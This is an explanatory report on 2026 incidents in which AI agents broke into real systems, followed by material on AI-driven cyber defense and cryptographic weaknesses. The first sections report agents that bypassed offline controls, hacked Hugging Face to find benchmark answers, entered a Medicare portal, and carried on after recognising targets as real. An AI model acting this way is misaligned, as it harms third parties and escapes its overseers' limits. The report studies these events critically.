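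OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to measure their full ability on ExploitGym, the collection of 898 patched flaws. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Agents that got stuck bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in to look for them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part.

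The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The agents reached five customer datasets that seemed related to benchmarks, but Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes to software it had shipped. The agents also got into four accounts on other services and took over a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

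The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Many had found the right answer to their task days earlier but wrongly believed the test would also check how they found it.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It also admitted missing early signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams had seen related behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI paused some training while it tightened security, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the intruder "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

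### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's four cases

An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system a few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the public didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released to parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program. It retrieved public and non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

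OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by August 12. It told the Australian government on September 10, 83 days after the intrusion, by writing to a mailbox for public tips. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticized the delay and the choice of mailbox, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

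The effects were smaller than at Hugging Face, but the cause is more troubling in one way. ExploitGym tasks require a model to attack software, so an agent that attacks the wrong target has misjudged the limits of its task. The Medicare agent was doing ordinary research that involved no hacking, though it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during capture-the-flag exercises, starting in April. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the first search had missed this case, and a wider search of 481 million records found no others.

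| Model | Effect | What the model did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | Treated the machine as part of the exercise and went on until its budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data | Recognized that the system was real in all four runs and carried on |
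| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them a security company's | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic called its three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior fits what people want. It had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. By then, the UK's AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during an AISI test. AISI had deliberately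 given the model internet access, so a false belief about being offline can't explain that case.

### What the intrusions add to the tests

Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face had a security team on watch and customers who could be harmed, and nobody had arranged a way in for the agents. The agents needed at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI concluded that models' "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Its president, Brockman, wrote in his essay that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

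Epoch AI argued that the models' skill was unsurprising because benchmarks and expert assessments had already pointed to it. OpenAI's own "High" rating for GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber capability supports this argument. The tests had measured what the models could do when asked, but not what they would do when a task seemed impossible and a real company might have the answer. An expert quoted by Scimex, an Australian science news service, similarly said that the danger developed through a sequence of actions, which no single benchmark score can capture.

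The incidents also give rare evidence about detection. Breach statistics mostly cover attacks that somebody noticed, while OpenAI and Anthropic found most of these intrusions by searching their own records. Hugging Face did notice its intruder. Its staff and AI agents had stopped the activity and begun to reconstruct it with open-source models before OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI's alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face told the public. This supports Bejtlich's idea that a defender needs to spot only one sign of an intruder, and the argument that open models help defenders.

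But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI specialists. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of its intrusion from OpenAI's email, and the three organizations in Anthropic's July report hadn't noticed theirs. Of these five victims, only Hugging Face detected the agents itself. Five cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and an agent told by a criminal to stay hidden might escape notice even more often.

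Anthropic said its models had broken in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex vulnerabilities. An agent that searches source code for bugs might have found one of the weaknesses, a flaw in how a company's application handled database queries, but would usually miss a weak password. The model that scanned 9,000 targets to find one it could enter chose that company only because it was easy to break into, so small organizations can't rely on being uninteresting to attackers.

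None of this gives a success rate for attackers. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to the three July incidents, but Anthropic didn't say how many runs reached any real system, so the fraction doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds when it tries. The models also ran without the safeguards that ordinary users face. When OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This result is encouraging for public products, but it doesn't apply to attackers who run open-weight models without safeguards.

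The incidents support the companies' warnings about the near future. They are much weaker evidence on whether defenders will eventually be ahead, because nobody measured how well the same models could have secured those systems beforehand.

### The open letter of August 27, 2026

OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face incident on August 26. The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies released an open letter on cyber defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the letter followed several breaches involving advanced AI models. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, doesn't mention those breaches.

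The letter predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months" as models around the world improve. There were already signs of this. Axios pointed to a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure, including one on US water systems that used what looked like an AI-written exploit. The letter gives no starting figure, so the prediction will be hard to check. Rapid7's finding that AI played a visible part in 8% of its incidents in the third quarter of 2026 could serve as a rough baseline. If the share were still 8% in mid-2027, the prediction would look wrong, or at least premature.

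The signatories wrote that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", and borrowed OpenAI's phrase "defenders' window" for it. They didn't say when it would close. They proposed three principles:

- Existing security won't be enough. The letter blames old bugs, excessive permissions, bad settings, weak logins and unpatched software, and says that security teams have long had too few resources.
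- More defenders need AI that is good at security work. One organization's tools and verified fixes can then protect many others.
- The response has to be collective and global, because cyber capabilities are advancing everywhere.

It then asks different things of four groups.

| Group | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Every organization | Treat defense as an urgent priority for leaders, fix the riskiest weaknesses first, and protect what can't be patched in other ways |
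| Security and technology companies | Test defenses against the strongest AI, help infrastructure operators install tools, and share information about threats |
| Governments | Fund defense for essential services, speed up trusted access, coordinate responses, and impose costs on attackers |
| Frontier AI companies | Provide responsible access, significant funding and hands-on help, and make AI agents traceable and accountable |

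The advice to organizations is sensible and fairly realistic. It recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and the strongest ones only for the hardest problems, which would let a small budget go further. It also notes that some equipment can't be patched without disrupting an essential service, a difficulty the companies tend to leave out when they announce bug-finding agents.

#### How the letter differs from earlier statements

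Several signatories had been less definite in their own statements. In April, Anthropic's researchers wrote that attackers "could" have the advantage in the short term, whereas the letter says that attacks "will" spread. Amazon's cloud security chief thought in 2024 that it was too early to say whom generative AI would favor. The letter doesn't answer that question either, so Amazon could sign it without contradicting him. Microsoft said in 2023 that it was shifting the balance of power toward defenders, but the letter doesn't repeat this claim.

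The letter reflects OpenAI's position more than any other signatory's. Its call for wider trusted access closely follows OpenAI's April plan, and its statement that "no single company should control the future" recalls OpenAI's objection to letting anyone decide centrally who may defend themselves. Anthropic signed the letter when only selected organizations could use its strongest models, six weeks before it opened them to any qualified defender who applied. OpenAI's emphasis had also changed since December 2025, when it warned that its own upcoming models were likely to pose a "high" risk, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported. The letter attributes the danger to models in general.

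The signatories now agree that attacks will get worse soon, that defenders still have time to prepare, and that hospitals and water utilities need money and people as well as software. About the long run, they say only that decisive action can make the digital world "much more secure". This conditional claim is weaker than Anthropic's prediction that defenders will eventually benefit more than attackers.

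The letter doesn't address the questions that divide its signatories, including which defenders should get the strongest models and whether companies should keep releasing open-weight models with advanced cyber skills. It also doesn't mention slowing AI development. The day before the letter, OpenAI had written of "pacing capabilities when needed", and four days after it, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate the pace of development across the industry "as soon as possible". The two companies could probably have agreed on a sentence about this, but many other companies would have had to sign it too.

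#### Criticism, and the case for signing

Axios observed that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. The letter calls for "significant funding" from AI companies without naming a sum. Anthropic's $35 million in credits that month belonged to a separate program. The letter says security companies should measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. Those are good measures, and regular figures on them would settle many of the disputes about AI and defense, but none of the signatories promised to publish any.

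A further objection is that AI developers are selling protection against a danger their own products help to create. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models to defenders, and the letter tells every organization to use such models. This is a reason to check the advice against other sources, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong. Intelligence agencies, which have no AI models to sell, made a similar forecast in June, warning in a joint statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

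The security firms that signed endorsed acting together on the grounds that AI gives more defenders specialist skills and makes routine security work faster and cheaper, and that a fix one firm has verified can help everyone with the same problem. These firms would gain customers from a rush to improve security, but the argument for sharing fixes is still sound, because companies duplicate work when each investigates the same flaw.

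### When the repair is a new standard

Cryptographic algorithms are the mathematical methods that keep messages secret and prove who sent them. If a programmer makes a mistake in using one, the maker can patch that program, but a weakness in the mathematics itself would expose every program that uses the algorithm, even those written correctly.

Repair then takes much longer. Cryptographers need a replacement that has survived years of attempts to break it, a standards body has to adopt it, and software makers must add it to their products. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before they can use it, so a bank can't finish the job alone. Some devices have the old method built into their hardware, and other systems may have to keep accepting it until owners replace those devices.

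A new encryption standard also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and that the hospital needs five years to change its encryption. An eavesdropper stores everything the hospital sends during those five years. If a practical attack on the old method appears in year 12, seven years after the hospital finished the change, the eavesdropper can still read records that should have stayed secret for another eight to 13 years. Ordinary patches can't recover stolen data either, but they do require the attacker to break in before the patch, whereas an eavesdropper only has to copy the traffic before the change and can then wait for a practical way to decrypt it.

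#### HAWK and 1024-bit RSA

The find-and-fix argument works very well for an algorithm that nobody uses yet, such as HAWK. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or program came from its claimed sender. It was designed to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing.

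Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work needed to break the key. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, reduces the work by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding this attack, and the discovery came before anyone depended on HAWK.

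Anthropic also reported a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. The weakened version had seven rounds of scrambling instead of the ten in AES-128. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* noted that neither result affected systems in use.

Cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the day after the announcement, thought the timing was fortunate. The world is already moving from older methods to new "post-quantum" ones, so AI can test the candidates before everyone adopts them. Green was optimistic only if AI doesn't break all of the hard mathematical problems on which cryptography could rely.

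In early November, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents guided by human experts had found two weaknesses in RSA, an older method for encryption and signatures, when it is used with 1024-bit keys. The research took only weeks. One weakness gets around older protections for signatures, and the other concerns breaking many keys at once, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). People should already have abandoned 1024-bit keys, since longer ones have been available for decades. As with an N-day flaw, anyone still exposed needs to upgrade, and those who haven't are likely to have old equipment or nobody to maintain it.

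#### The December disclosures

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 are the hardest case because they affect cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies had told the US government privately. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that on December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems, disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries that "impact the security" of some cryptography in current use. The NSA urged everyone to move to post-quantum standards sooner, and eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call.

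*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the public messages that week as confusing. On November 30, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later, the NSA issued its warning but also joined a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies fell sharply. The joint statement of December 5 was partly an attempt to calm the public.

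In that statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses had always existed, didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and had nothing to do with Anthropic's announcement of November 30. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common cryptography. They didn't name the weakened algorithms, which protects users who can't switch yet but leaves outside experts unable to judge how serious the problem is.

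Discovering these weaknesses does little good until organizations replace the algorithms. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which are rich and knew about the problem before the public did, don't expect to finish their move until 2027. The remedy also depends on the new standards resisting attack. HAWK failed while it was still a candidate, and the attack of November 30 shows that AI is already searching the adopted standards for weaknesses. Even an impractical attack is a reason to design systems so that their owners can change algorithms again, though it doesn't justify delaying the move.

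### The request for a pause

US officials also tried to give defenders time by asking the companies to pause research that could help break the encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They hadn't broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether all of them paused the work after the government asked. *The New York Times* reported that the request to OpenAI and Anthropic came from the NSA, which wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with the agency. The companies' joint statement announced no pause.

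The officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. The summer's incidents make such a theft more plausible. OpenAI's agents had taken over one of its own research clusters, so a skilled outsider might also find a way in. Keeping a discovery secret no longer protects the public once someone steals it from the company.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued against slowing the research in her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supported careful disclosure but thought nobody could assume such discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stopped, others could find the same weaknesses and keep them secret. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article in their statement and added that cryptographic systems earn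 trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

Her argument is strongest for the post-quantum standards. Many organizations haven't installed them yet, so a serious flaw would be much easier to repair now than in 2035, and a pause would leave the world moving to methods that the best tools had not tested. Her argument is weaker for algorithms that everyone knows must be replaced. Another attack on those wouldn't change the advice, and a thief could use it against people who haven't switched yet. Some of that work may still be worthwhile, because knowing how close an attack is to being practical would show whether a bank has five years to finish switching or only one.
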